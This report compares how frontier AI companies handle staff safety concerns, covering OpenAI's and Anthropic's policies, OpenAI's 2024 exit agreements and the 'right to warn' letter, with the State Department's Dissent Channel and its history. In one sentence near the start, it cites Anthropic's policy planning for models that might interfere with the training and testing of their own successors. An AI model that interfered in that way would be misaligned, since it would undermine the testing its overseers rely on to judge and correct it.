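# How AI companies handle safety concerns from their own staff, compared with government dissent channels

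## What problem do these escalation routes address?

An escalation route is any formal way for an employee to take a concern past their manager. Most large organisations have at least one, such as a hotline or a compliance office. Some US government agencies also run dissent channels, where staff can tell senior officials they think a policy is wrong. *Stifling Dissent*, a report by the Project On Government Oversight, reviewed the channels at six agencies. One of these channels is the State Department's Dissent Channel, which diplomats have used since 1971 to raise objections with the department's most senior officials. More recently, some companies that build the most capable AI systems have published their own routes for staff who think a model, or a decision about one, is dangerous.

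All these routes are meant for an employee who sees a danger that leaders have missed, discounted, or knowingly accepted, when nobody outside can see enough to object. If leaders missed the danger, telling the right person may be enough. If they discounted it, the employee needs a better argument and a reader who cannot easily dismiss it. A danger they knowingly accepted is much harder to address, because they already understand the concern and it has not changed their decision.

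### What insiders can see

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They describe some of the possible harms as catastrophic. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic plans for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and for models that might interfere with the training and testing of their own successors.

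That document is a scaling policy, a company's published commitments on the tests and safeguards it will require as its models grow more capable. OpenAI's counterpart is the Preparedness Framework. Under it, according to Fortune (2025), the company monitors its models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking. Anthropic calls its policy a voluntary framework and issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

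A company's board of directors oversees the executives and can dismiss the chief executive. The board is often the last place inside the company where an employee can raise a concern, but it does not usually make launch decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for the scaling policy, judge whether the company has adequately assessed a model's risks and then inform the board. They need the board's approval only when the company's case relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models pose anyway.

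An AI company's staff see more than outsiders do. Anthropic promises to show the full version of its periodic risk reports to at least 200 employees, while the public gets a version without trade secrets and other sensitive details. The company notes that these employees will be in a position to raise concerns if the public version leaves out too much. It also promises outside review in some circumstances. But companies use their models internally before releasing them, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article from late 2025, argues that insiders who speak up are vital to identifying dangers at that stage. It also argues that they are probably the only way for the public to learn whether a company is applying its voluntary standards at all. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports such insiders, makes much the same argument in *AI Companies*,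 an open call for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI is a campaign group with an interest in the conclusion, but Anthropic's own reliance on its staff as a check supports the argument.

Diplomats and AI safety researchers are in similar positions. An embassy officer who reads classified reports and talks to the local government may conclude that US policy is heading for disaster, but she does not make the policy, and the public has no means of judging it. The State Department tells applicants on its careers site that staff must publicly defend US policy despite personal reservations, that they can dissent through an internal channel, and that they may consider resigning if they cannot defend the policy. *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017), a Congressional Research Service report, lists four options for a career diplomat who faces an unwelcome order: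 follow it, seek a post that it does not affect, use the Dissent Channel, or resign. A safety researcher knows things about an unreleased model that she is not allowed to tell outsiders, and she has no vote on its launch. Her options are nearly the same as the diplomat's: go along with the launch, change teams, object, or leave.

### Dissent, whistleblowing and grievance

Dissent, whistleblowing and personal grievances are different kinds of employee complaint, and calling almost all of them "whistleblowing", as people do, causes confusion. Dissent is an objection to a decision or policy, which may break no law or rule. Whistleblowing is reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the organisation. In the clearest cases, the whistleblower alleges that somebody broke a rule. A personal grievance concerns the employee's own treatment, such as an unfair evaluation or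 a bullying manager.

The State Department separates policy dissent, suspected wrongdoing and personnel complaints. *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of the department's manual, limits use of the channel to substantive foreign policy issues. Staff who suspect lawbreaking, mismanagement or fraud may go to the Inspector General, the department's internal investigator. Staff may not use the channel for personnel matters with no significant bearing on policy, but the U.S. Code gives members of the Foreign Service, the corps of career diplomats, a separate grievance procedure.

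According to The Foreign Service Journal (2023), some early messages in the State Department's Dissent Channel dealt with waste, fraud and management problems, and the channel narrowed to foreign policy as other mechanisms appeared, including whistleblower laws and an Office of Inspector General in 1986. This left a gap, and in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) a diplomat complained that the department still had no good structure for dissent about how it manages its own people.

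AI companies categorize concerns differently. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) distinguishes misconduct from "AI safety concerns", and excludes purely interpersonal issues from misconduct unless they involve a breach of law or policy. A safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could pose a risk of harm, so employees don't need to identify a broken rule. Anthropic has described a general forum for suggesting safety improvements and an anonymous channel for reporting suspected violations of its scaling policy. AIWI points out that the policy behind the anonymous channel does not cover other misconduct or every breach of the law.

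Real complaints rarely fit a single category. A researcher who thinks a launch was reckless may have argued with her manager about it and then received a bad review. Transformer notes that tech companies sometimes dispute whether a source is a whistleblower or merely a disgruntled employee, but a person can be both. For AI, the overlap between dissent and whistleblowing is more important. Someone who reports a serious danger that no rule addresses is doing both, and a procedure written for rule-breaking may not cover her report.

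### Who knows the name, and where the report goes

A confidential report has a named author, and the recipients must not reveal the name. Dissent Channel messages work this way, and the State Department's template for them begins with the author's name and post. When a report is anonymous, even the recipients do not know who wrote it. OpenAI's staff, for example, can use a hotline that lets the company reply without learning who they are. Anonymity protects better against a hostile boss, but it makes reports that depend on expert judgement harder to assess, because the reader cannot weigh the author's experience or go through the data with them. And if only six people worked on a test, the author of an anonymous criticism of it may soon be identified.

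An internal report stays within the organisation, while an external one goes to a regulator, a legislature, the press or the public. Employers treat these outside recipients very differently. OpenAI tells staff they are free to report to government authorities without notifying the company first, but lists media leaks as an example of misconduct. The State Department requires review before its staff speak publicly on matters of departmental concern, but exempts internal dissent and legally protected whistleblower disclosures.

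Most people seem to raise concerns internally before going outside their organisation. AIWI cites a 2021 report from the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, in which three-quarters of award recipients had first raised the matter within their own organisations. The proportion may not carry over to AI, because it covers only people whose tips succeeded, and in finance, where the rules are mature.

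### Two invented cases

Suppose a frontier AI company's scaling policy requires it to test, before each launch, whether the new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

In Case A, the company runs the test and the model passes. One researcher thinks the test was too weak. The team had four days, asked fairly simple questions, and never gave the model the search tools customers will have. She believes a longer attempt would have uncovered a dangerous ability. She tells her manager and the executives responsible for the launch, who listen, disagree, and release the model without the company having broken any written rule.

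In Case B, the company releases the model without running the test, perhaps because a deadline was close or somebody assumed that the previous model's results would do. The researcher looks for the results and finds none. She complains that the company skipped a test its policy requires. The model may be perfectly safe, and she does not claim otherwise. Case B is the clearer breach, though Case A may well be more dangerous.

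A channel built for one of these cases can easily fail to resolve the other. Case B depends on whether the company ran the test. An investigator with access to the records can find out without knowing much biology, provided he does not work for the people who approved the launch. He can then report the breach and have the company run the test. If the same investigator receives Case A, he will look up the policy, find the test on file and close the matter. He will be right that nobody violated the policy, but the test will still be weak. Resolving Case A requires someone who understands the test well enough to see its weakness and has the power to order a better one or hold back the model.

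The opposite mistake is to send Case B through a channel meant for disagreement. A senior official reads the message and replies with the leadership's reasons for thinking the launch acceptable. The official has then treated a broken commitment as a difference of opinion, and nobody has established what happened. The official may also report to the people who broke the commitment.

OpenAI's policy shows how the two cases can end up being treated alike. Its examples of safety concerns include gaps in launch processes, which is roughly Case A, and noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, which is Case B. OpenAI says it reviews such concerns to check that the right people are making the decision with enough information, and that this review is not a formal investigation. It does investigate misconduct, but a breach of its own AI safety policies counts as misconduct only if it was intentional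 or also broke the law. An accidental Case B might therefore get the review meant for Case A. For Case A, OpenAI asks staff to consider whether the decision had good intent, sound reasoning and real debate behind it. If it did, OpenAI says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is sensible advice for most office arguments, but it gives little help to someone who thinks an honest and well-debated decision is dangerous.

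A company can also turn one case into the other by editing its policy. Fortune reported that when OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, objected that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular purpose). Skipping a required test of that kind would have been Case B before the revision, but afterwards an employee who thought the omission reckless could raise it only as a Case A concern.

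Anthropic made a broader change in 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. The current version presents its more ambitious safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The change leaves employees with fewer commitments to hold the company to, so more of their possible objections would be dissent from its policy rather than reports that it had broken a commitment.

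### How the two employers differ

A US diplomat works for an elected government. Voters choose the president who sets foreign policy, and Congress can question officials about it. An unelected officer who blocked a lawful policy would in effect overrule the voters, which is a fair reason to give her a hearing but no veto. Executives at a private AI company answer to its owners, yet they decide how much risk to accept on behalf of a public that never chose them. The case for deferring to leadership is weaker there, but it still has some force, because somebody has to decide, and a company in which any researcher could stop a launch would release very little. Transformer describes a related fear among executives that strong whistleblower protections could make their companies unmanageable.

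Job security differs too, though less than it used to. Transformer reports that most OpenAI staff work at will, as is usual in America, so the company may dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. Staff at such companies often hold equity, and those who lose their jobs may also lose lucrative future payouts. Equity also gives them a personal interest in the company's value, which a public alarm about safety might damage. Federal civil servants have traditionally been safer. Many have a right to notice before dismissal and can appeal to an independent board, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026). Foreign Service officers work under separate career rules and must leave if they do not earn promotion within a set period.

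The government has been dismantling part of this protection. In February 2026 its central personnel agency, the Office of Personnel Management, issued *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service*, a rule that makes "policy-influencing" career posts at-will positions without the usual appeals. In June President Trump applied it to about 8,000 employees (Wagner 2026, *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*). State Department posts were among those affected (Wagner 2026, *Trump strips civil-service protections from thousands of feds*), and by August the department was looking for more to convert (Heckman 2026, *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers*). The Congressional Research Service describes the rule as a change to the civil service and does not mention Foreign Service officers.

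Diplomats have other reasons to feel insecure. *Trust is Gone* (2026), a report by their union, the American Foreign Service Association, describes mass layoffs and political loyalty tests. It says the senior Foreign Service shrank from roughly 1,200 members in January 2025 to about 725 in October 2026. Some of the 1,061 members who answered the union's survey said that reports from the field must now reflect Washington's political views. Because respondents volunteered, the survey cannot show how common that experience is. Even so, career diplomats in 2026 have less of the job security that traditionally left them free to object.

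The two employers also keep different kinds of secrets. The government classifies information to protect national security, and an official who leaks it can go to prison. A diplomat may even have to classify her own dissent message. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it. An employee who reveals one more often faces dismissal or a lawsuit, though stealing trade secrets can also be a crime. Some of what AI companies withhold is sensitive for both commercial and security reasons. Anthropic's reasons for cutting material from its public risk reports include protecting intellectual property and preventing someone from using the information to cause harm. According to Transformer, executives worry that staff will release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. They have reason to worry, but almost all of the evidence held by the researcher in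 Case A consists of trade secrets about how the company tested the model and what the model did.

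## How does the State Department's Dissent Channel work?

The Dissent Channel lets State Department employees send the Secretary of State objections to US foreign policy without their superiors' approval. The employee signs the message, and the Policy Planning Staff (the Secretary's policy office) sends copies to a short list of senior officials and must answer her in writing. The department built this procedure in stages between 1967 and 1972. Its leaders wanted to get better ideas from junior staff and to stop staff from taking their disagreements to the newspapers.

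### How the channel began

In the early 1950s Senator Joseph McCarthy hunted for communists in the State Department. The department responded by punishing its China specialists and cracking down on dissent, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2000). Attitudes shifted only when large numbers of diplomats came to doubt the Vietnam War. In 1967 Secretary of State Dean Rusk set up the Open Forum, a volunteer panel of ten junior and mid-level officers, to collect ideas from their colleagues and pick out those worth pursuing. William Marsh, an early member, called it "a steam valve, not a steam turbine". The panel received 150 submissions in its first year, of which ten concerned policy and just one questioned the American role in Vietnam.

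In the spring of 1970, a group of Foreign Service officers bypassed the panel and signed a letter to Secretary of State William Rogers opposing the invasion of Cambodia. They circulated copies to gather more signatures, and somebody leaked one to the press. President Nixon called U. Alexis Johnson, the Under Secretary for Political Affairs, at two in the morning and demanded that he fire the signers at once. Johnson stalled until the anger passed. Rogers tacitly approved of the delay because he saw that making martyrs of the signers would not help an already controversial policy.

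Accounts differ on how many people signed the letter. *Dissent in the Kissinger Era* (Gurman, 2011) gives 20, while *Dissent in the Foreign Service* (Bird, 1984) gives 50, as Johnson did in his memoirs. In a declassified record that the National Security Archive (2023) posted, the veteran diplomat Averell Harriman asks a colleague whether he was among the 250 State Department people who had signed a protest. Fifty is the best-supported number for the letter, because Johnson was the official who had to protect its signers. Harriman may have been counting staff of every kind, or a later round of signatures.

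In *The State Department Dissent Channel*, Berndt (a department historian) and Holzer (a diplomat who once oversaw the channel) date the letter to November 1970. That cannot be right, because the diplomats' professional association wrote to Nixon on 11 May that year to assure him of their loyalty after a protest over Cambodia had become public. The Foreign Service Journal (1970) printed the association's letter in its June issue.

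The reform that produced the Dissent Channel was already under way when the Cambodia letter was written. In January 1970 William Macomber, the department's head of administration, launched a review by 13 task forces. Their report came out that November with more than 500 recommendations and barely mentioned Southeast Asia. One recommendation was that officers should be free to submit a dissenting statement. Langbart (2017), in *The Dissent Channel of the Department of State*, describes the channel as a direct outgrowth of this management reform, in which Vietnam played only a part. Langbart is an archivist at the National Archives and reproduces the founding documents, so his account deserves some weight. Still, the Cambodia affair must have made the recommendation harder to ignore.

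In February 1971, the State Department began allowing officers who could not agree with a report or recommendation to say so in writing "without fear of pressure or penalty". But nobody had decided who would receive these statements or whether anyone had to answer them. The Blood Telegram, an April 1971 protest from the consulate in Dhaka that people often call the first Dissent Channel message, was sent before the department settled these questions.

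The department cabled its first instructions for dissenters to all posts on 4 November 1971. The chair of the Open Forum objected that nothing in them obliged the department to act on a dissent. The Forum wanted one office to take charge, pass each message to a small group of senior officials, and respond to the Forum's recommendations. In December Rogers gave the job to the office that later became the Policy Planning Staff, and the department issued the full procedure on 8 April 1972. The channel's most distinctive features, its named readers and its obligatory reply, therefore owe much to pressure from staff.

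### Keeping dissent in-house

The November 1971 cable also included a request that all dissent remain, "at least in the first instance, in-house". Less than three weeks later, according to Bird, the New York Times suggested that the department had designed the channel to curb leaks. In October 1973, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told staff that leaders should hear dissent, but that he expected officers to keep it in the channels provided and that ambassadors would control its expression. In 1984, Secretary George Shultz was still warning the Open Forum about leaks to the press.

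Gurman takes the most sceptical view of the channel. She argued in The Foreign Service Journal (2011) that the Nixon administration presented it to the public as a way to give ordinary diplomats more influence, but that it succeeded mainly in quelling dissent by a method the public could accept. The cable and Kissinger's guidance are good evidence that containing dissent was one purpose from the start. But Macomber's review began months before the Cambodia leak, and the department promised dissenters a reply, which it had no need to do if it only wanted to silence them.

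Berndt and Holzer defend the secrecy, arguing that people write more candidly when they expect only a few senior readers, and that a leaked message is used politically against its author or the officials who received it. Secrecy is a reasonable trade-off for someone who wants to change the Secretary's mind, but a poor one for someone who has concluded that this won't happen.

### Who may write, and about what

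The Dissent Channel's rules are in chapter 2 FAM 070 of the Foreign Affairs Manual, the department's rulebook. The details below come from the State Department's edition of 25 April 1998, and the department may have changed particular provisions since then. The Congressional Research Service described the same offices and deadlines as current in April 2017. A neighbouring chapter, the State Department's *Post Organization* (2026), lists the Dissent Channel as an option for staff and refers them to 2 FAM 070, so the channel still exists, at least formally.

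Any US citizen employed by the State Department, at home or abroad, may use the Dissent Channel. So may staff of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), and in 1998 the rule also covered two smaller agencies whose functions the department has since taken over. Contractors may not use the channel, nor may retirees unless the department has re-employed them. Non-citizens are also excluded, and they are a large group. The Congressional Research Service counted 50,400 locally employed staff in 2017, about twice the Foreign Service and Civil Service combined. Many of them are foreign nationals, who may know the host country better than the American officers they work for.

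The channel is limited to substantive foreign policy, so it also excludes disputes over whether a document is properly classified. About 50 of the first 200 messages dealt with general topics such as housing allowances. The 1998 edition of the rules was meant to end such messages, but an official who monitored the channel found that several of the 11 messages in 2001 still did not comply.

Berndt and Holzer sort the messages about foreign policy into objections to a policy itself, objections to how the department is carrying it out, and appeals against a decision that the dissenter knows or suspects leaders have made but not yet put into effect. An officer can therefore accept a policy's goal and still use the channel to say that a particular step towards it is too weak or too harsh.

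The department expects employees to try the normal channels first. They and their supervisors should make every effort to include differing views in their embassy's reports to Washington. The Dissent Channel is for views that employees cannot communicate fully and in time by ordinary means, for instance because a dispute inside the embassy has kept those views out of its reports. Holzer, who has been on the receiving end of the process, says urgency can sometimes justify going straight to the Dissent Channel. She also notes that most disagreement in the department happens in memos and meetings, where she thinks it belongs.

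An officer who is unsure whether her case qualifies can ask the Policy Planning Staff in confidence. That office can reject a message that does not meet the criteria, which gives it some discretion over what the Secretary receives. Off-topic complaints are easy to identify, but whether an officer could have raised her concern by ordinary means is a matter of judgement. The rules provide no appeal if the office decides against her, although she can complain to the Inspector General if she thinks someone has deliberately blocked her message.

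### From message to reply

The dissenter writes a telegram or memorandum to the director of the Policy Planning Staff. The subject line must include the words "Dissent Channel", because a mislabelled message may reach the wrong people and lose its confidentiality.

A dissent message does not need clearance, the approval from other offices that most official documents in the department require before they go out. Clearance tends to weaken an argument, and any office in the chain can delay a document. The department encourages the author to show the message to her supervisor but does not require it. At an embassy, the ambassador or a designated subordinate must authorise prompt transmission of any dissent message they receive, and doing so does not imply agreement.

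This stops the ambassador from blocking a message. Bird recounts that in 1977 Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Melbourne, began sending his reports through the channel after his embassy refused to forward them. The channel does not keep the message secret from the ambassador, however, and an officer abroad may have to hand her criticism to the person she is criticising.

On receiving a message, the Policy Planning Staff must immediately send copies to:

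- the Secretary of State
- the Deputy Secretary
- the Under Secretary for Political Affairs
- the Executive Secretary, who runs the Secretary's secretariat
- the chair of the Open Forum

If the author works for another agency, that agency's head also gets a copy. The director of the Policy Planning Staff may add other senior officials to inform them or get their help with the reply, but must take the author's wishes into account. Nobody else may see the message or learn who wrote it.

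It is easier to require that the Secretary receive a copy of each dissent message than to ensure that he reads it. In 1984 a group within the Open Forum complained that neither the Secretary nor the Under Secretary ever saw the messages. In October 2021 Secretary Antony Blinken told staff that he was reading and answering every one. Neither account is neutral, since the group was campaigning for reform and Blinken was describing his own conduct, but the contrast suggests that much depends on who holds the office.

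The director must acknowledge a message within two working days and provide a substantive reply "normally within 30-60 working days" (about six to twelve weeks). In 1984, the target was 30 days, according to Bird. The word "normally" allows for delay, and the rules set no penalty for a late answer. They also don't pause the policy while the author waits, so an officer who objects to an imminent decision may get a reply within the department's target time but after the decision has taken effect.

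The reply must address the substance of the message, but nobody has to change anything in response. It comes from an office that works for the Secretary, whose policy the dissenter is usually criticising.

The department forbids reprisals against employees who use the channel and any negative mention of their dissent in performance evaluations. The procedure "was intended for individual employees engaged with an issue", according to The Foreign Service Journal (2017), but mass signings have since become common. A 2017 message against President Trump's first travel ban gathered about 1,000 signatures, which The Nation's *The History of the State Department's Dissent Channel* calls by far the most in the department's history. Staff had circulated the draft electronically, and the Congressional Research Service noted that having so many signers made confidentiality hard to control. More than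 100 employees signed a message two days after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, according to the National Security Archive's *2021 Documents in Review* (2021).

The Bulwark's *Hundreds of State Dept. Officials Sign Dissent Cable* reported that a later message urging Secretary Marco Rubio to stop dismantling USAID drew hundreds of signers, some of them anonymous. The 1998 template does not provide for anonymous co-signers. The number of signers shows how strongly they felt, though the channel was not meant for that purpose.

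### Who checks the process

Under the 1998 rules, two people outside the Policy Planning Staff's chain of command help oversee the Dissent Channel. The Inspector General investigates complaints that someone has blocked a message, revealed its author's name or punished the author. The chair of the Open Forum monitors the channel day to day and must clear every reply before it goes out.

The chair's independence has caused conflict. The panel elected its own chair, but in the 1980s it operated out of the same policy office whose replies the chair was supposed to check. In 1983 the chair, John Reinertson, wrote directly to the Secretary to say that the office's answer to a dissent about sanctions on Poland was inadequate. Officials in the policy office were furious. One of them, Harry Jones, complained that Reinertson had offered his own view of the policy and hadn't shown anyone in the office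 his memo before sending it. Reinertson replied that his duty to ensure adequate answers gave him direct access to the Secretary.

Both had a point, since checking only whether a reply went out on time does little for the person who dissented, and judging whether the reply is any good soon leads to arguments about policy. Open Forum members responded with 17 proposals, including a separate budget, a full-time chair and vice chair, and a move from the policy office to the Secretary's office. The 1998 rules gave the chair a copy of each message and a formal say over replies, but left the Policy Planning Staff in charge of everything else.

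It is unclear who does the monitoring now. Berndt and Holzer confirmed in late 2023 that the Policy Planning Staff still ran the channel, and the Open Forum was still holding events then. But since 8 April 2025, the entries for both bodies in the State Department's manual chapter, *Office of the Secretary of State* (2025), have contained only a note that the section is under review. Nearly every other office in the chapter has the same note, so it doesn't suggest that the Dissent Channel was singled out. Still, an employee cannot learn from the published chapter whether anyone outside the Policy Planning Staff still has to approve the reply to her message.

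### How often staff use it

Berndt and Holzer count 404 Dissent Channel messages in the department's retired files. The messages averaged almost nine a year from 1972 to 2017, with a record of 33 in 1977. The Foreign Service and Civil Service together had about 25,000 employees in 2017, so nine messages would be about one for every 2,800 employees. There are far more signers than messages, but formal dissent is still rare.

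Other counts show the same overall pattern but differ in detail. Bird gives 28 messages for 1977, while The Foreign Service Journal gave 30. In 2000 the Journal reported three messages for 1997, but in 2011 it reported nine for that year. The secrecy of the files and disagreement over what qualifies as a dissent message probably explain some of the differences.

Use of the channel peaked under President Carter, when staff sent 75 messages in four years, or about 19 a year. Under Reagan and the first President Bush, they sent 84 in twelve years, or seven a year. The number fell in the early 1980s, to five in 1983 and three in 1984 by the time Bird published his article that November. From 1994 to 2010, the yearly total averaged about six and ranged from one, in 2002 and 2008, to 14 in 2010.

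The department's leaders and its dissenters differed over the cause of the fall in dissents in the early 1980s. Reinertson blamed fear of retribution, which he called fairly pervasive, and many officers told Bird that they were afraid to use the channel. Alfred Atherton, who ran the Foreign Service's personnel system, suggested that the fall might reflect success, because staff could get alternative views into policy papers by ordinary means. Michael Armacost, the Under Secretary for Political Affairs, said that he did not know whether orthodoxy or fear was the cause. His uncertainty was reasonable, because staff may send few dissents when they are content, when they are afraid, or when they think that nobody will listen.

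So few messages were filed each year that one person's could be mistaken for a trend. Purcell, the labour officer in Melbourne, filed as many as a dozen in the peak year of 1977, perhaps a third or more of that year's total. The Carter years would still stand out without him, and Bird reports general agreement that the administration had encouraged use of the channel.

Outsiders know much less about what the messages contained, especially the recent ones. The department released many of the older messages in 2018, after the National Security Archive, a research group, sued for them under freedom of information law. By late 2023 all of those were at least 35 years old. The department keeps more recent dissents classified, so the public sees them mainly through leaks.

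### Cases A and B under these rules

In Case A, a company ran a required safety test that one researcher thought was too weak, and in Case B, the company skipped the test. A similar diplomatic case could involve department rules that require an embassy to check a foreign army unit's human rights record before American soldiers train it.

In the diplomatic Case A, the embassy runs the check and the unit passes. A political officer thinks the check was worthless because her colleagues searched some newspapers and never spoke to anyone from the villages where the unit had served. She argues with the ambassador and loses. Her objection concerns how the department carries out a policy, and she has tried the normal route, so she can use the Dissent Channel. The ambassador has to let her send the message. The Secretary and the other named officials receive copies, and they can order a better check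 or call off the training.

One weakness here is that the named readers don't have to know anything about this army, and the Policy Planning Staff may ask the officials who approved the training to help with the answer. Another is timing, because if the training begins in a month, a reply that meets the deadline can easily come too late.

In the diplomatic Case B, nobody ran the check. The officer's complaint is that the embassy broke a rule, which is a matter for the Inspector General, so the Policy Planning Staff could reject a Dissent Channel message about it. An investigator can establish whether the check took place, but a complaint to the Inspector General does not guarantee the officer the Dissent Channel's named readers or its deadlines for acknowledgement and reply.

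A 1974 message shows why it is useful to separate policy dissent from reports of lawbreaking. Before the department had its present Inspector General's office, a diplomat in Honduras used the Dissent Channel to report "blatantly illegal" requests from members of Congress, including one to smuggle gemstones in a diplomatic pouch. The department replied that its guidance on congressional travel was adequate, according to History News Network's *Department of State’s Dissent Channel Revealed*. The reply treated an allegation of lawbreaking as a question about policy. It might have been a fair answer if the diplomat had only wanted the guidance changed.

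The political officer may well believe both that the embassy skipped the check and that training this unit would be a mistake whatever the check might have found. She would then have to write to the Inspector General about the missing check and separately to the Policy Planning Staff about the training. The investigator could confirm the breach without considering whether the training was wise, and the Secretary could answer her about the training before anyone had established that the check was missing.

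## What did the 2024 "right to warn" letter ask of AI companies?

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff who think their company is taking a dangerous risk raise their concerns with the board, regulators and outside experts and, if that failed, with the public. The letter followed a dispute over the papers that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign.

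### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which employees earn in stages. They would normally expect to keep any vested equity when they leave. But in exit papers, OpenAI (2024) told a departing employee that anyone with vested equity had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep it. The release became void unless the employee signed it within seven days.

People who signed OpenAI's agreement promised not to make disparaging statements to any third party in a way calculated to harm the company's reputation. This promise had no end date. They also promised to discuss the terms only with a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and their immediate family. In return, they received only equity they had already earned. If they broke either promise, OpenAI could sue for damages and take the equity back.

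Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, resigned that April and refused to sign. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi reprinted Kokotajlo's statement that he and his wife valued his freedom to speak more than the equity, which he expected to lose.

The news site Vox reported on the agreements in May, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised. On 23 May, the company told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released former staff from it, except where the promise was mutual.

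The release left some people unsure what they could say. William Saunders, another former researcher, noted that in some emails OpenAI said only that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, was released outright from the non-disparagement clause, but then realised that he was still barred from mentioning that the agreement existed, so he had to ask permission to say he had been released.

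Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee now at the AI evaluation group METR, thought the non-disparagement clause restricted criticism less than ordinary confidentiality agreements did. Those agreements already barred any criticism based on what a person had seen inside the company, so the clause only affected criticism based on public information. If she was right, OpenAI could withdraw the clause and staff would still be unable to say most of what outsiders would want to know.

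### Who signed, and why

The letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), appeared on 4 June. Eleven of the 13 signers were current or former OpenAI employees. Five former employees signed by name: Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other six signed anonymously, and four of them still worked at OpenAI. The last two signers were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind and had previously been at Anthropic. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

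Nanda was the only signer who gave his name while employed at one of the companies. He said he had nothing to warn about at either of his employers and wanted to show that the letter was not just about OpenAI. AIWI reports that he still works at Google DeepMind, which is mildly reassuring, but he had not accused his employer of anything. The four current OpenAI employees all withheld their names, which suggests they expected trouble, although thezvi pointed out that the signers were a small fraction of OpenAI's present and past staff.

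The signers argued that AI companies know a lot about what their models can do and how weak their safeguards are, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Governments could demand only some of this information, and the public could demand none of it. That left current and former employees among the few people able to hold the companies accountable, yet their confidentiality agreements let them complain only to the company that might be causing the problem.

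### The four principles

The signers asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that bar criticism of it over risk-related concerns, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a "verifiably anonymous" process for current and former employees to raise risk-related concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
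3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former employees raise these concerns with the same recipients or with the public, as long as they appropriately protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not punish present or former staff for making confidential information about risks public once other routes have failed.

The first principle would have ruled out OpenAI's exit agreements, but its ban on retaliation is narrow because it covers only vested benefits. A company could fire a critic, let her keep the equity she had earned, and still comply. The third principle asks companies to allow staff to raise concerns, which implies that they shouldn't fire people for doing so, but it doesn't mention dismissal.

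The third and fourth principles both cover going public. The third would allow an employee to say publicly that she thinks her company's testing is inadequate, as long as she keeps its secrets. The fourth covers an employee who has to disclose confidential information to make her case. The signers accepted that she should reveal no more than necessary and that she should try an adequate anonymous process first, once one existed. Until then, they said, staff should remain free to take their concerns to the public.

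### Why the second principle names three recipients

The board can overrule the executives, so it is the recipient best able to stop a launch. But board members may know little about testing AI models, and they usually hear about the company's work from the executives. A regulator is independent of the company and may have the legal power to demand documents and impose penalties. An independent expert body could judge the technical argument, but the signers did not ask for it to have power to act on its conclusions.

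Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, described how this might work. A concern would go anonymously and simultaneously to every board member, to an official at a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) if it fell within that agency's remit, and to a technically trained employee of a government body without regulatory power. His example of a bad system was a phone line to a single board member who could work out who was calling and might suppress anything embarrassing. With several recipients, no one can suppress the concern alone.

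Saunders also gave an example of misuse by staff, in which an employee fills a whistleblower form with trade secrets unrelated to any concern, hoping someone outside will leak them.

The expert body would be the most useful addition in Case A, where the company ran a required safety test that one researcher considers too weak. It could tell the board whether four days of simple questions were enough to rule out a dangerous ability. A regulator would probably have no rule to apply. In Case B, where the company skipped the test, the board could establish the facts without much technical help. The FTC might also take an interest, because it polices deceptive business practices and the company had publicly promised to run the test.

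The signers thought ordinary whistleblower law was inadequate because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Kokotajlo told TIME that no rules covered much of the potentially dangerous work that companies could be doing. Neither Case A nor Case B would necessarily have involved a crime in 2024. Hilton was particularly concerned about cases like B. He praised OpenAI's Preparedness Framework but noted that an employee who found the company breaking such a commitment could report it only to the company itself, possibly with no way to do so anonymously.

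Legislators have since passed laws that cover some of these risks, but in 2024 one of the proposed recipients of staff concerns barely existed. When Saunders (2024) testified to the Senate that September, he was still asking Congress to create an independent oversight organisation.

### Compared with the Dissent Channel

The anonymous process in the second principle is broader than the State Department's channel in most respects, but it would not guarantee an answer.

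| | Process requested in the letter | Dissent Channel (1998 rules) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Current and former employees | US citizens employed by the department or certain other agencies; no contractors, and no retirees unless re-employed |
| Subject | Any risk-related concern | Substantive foreign policy |
| Recipients | Board, regulators and an independent expert body | The Secretary of State and a few other senior officials |
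| Author's name | Hidden from everyone, in a way that can be verified | Known to the recipients, who must protect it |
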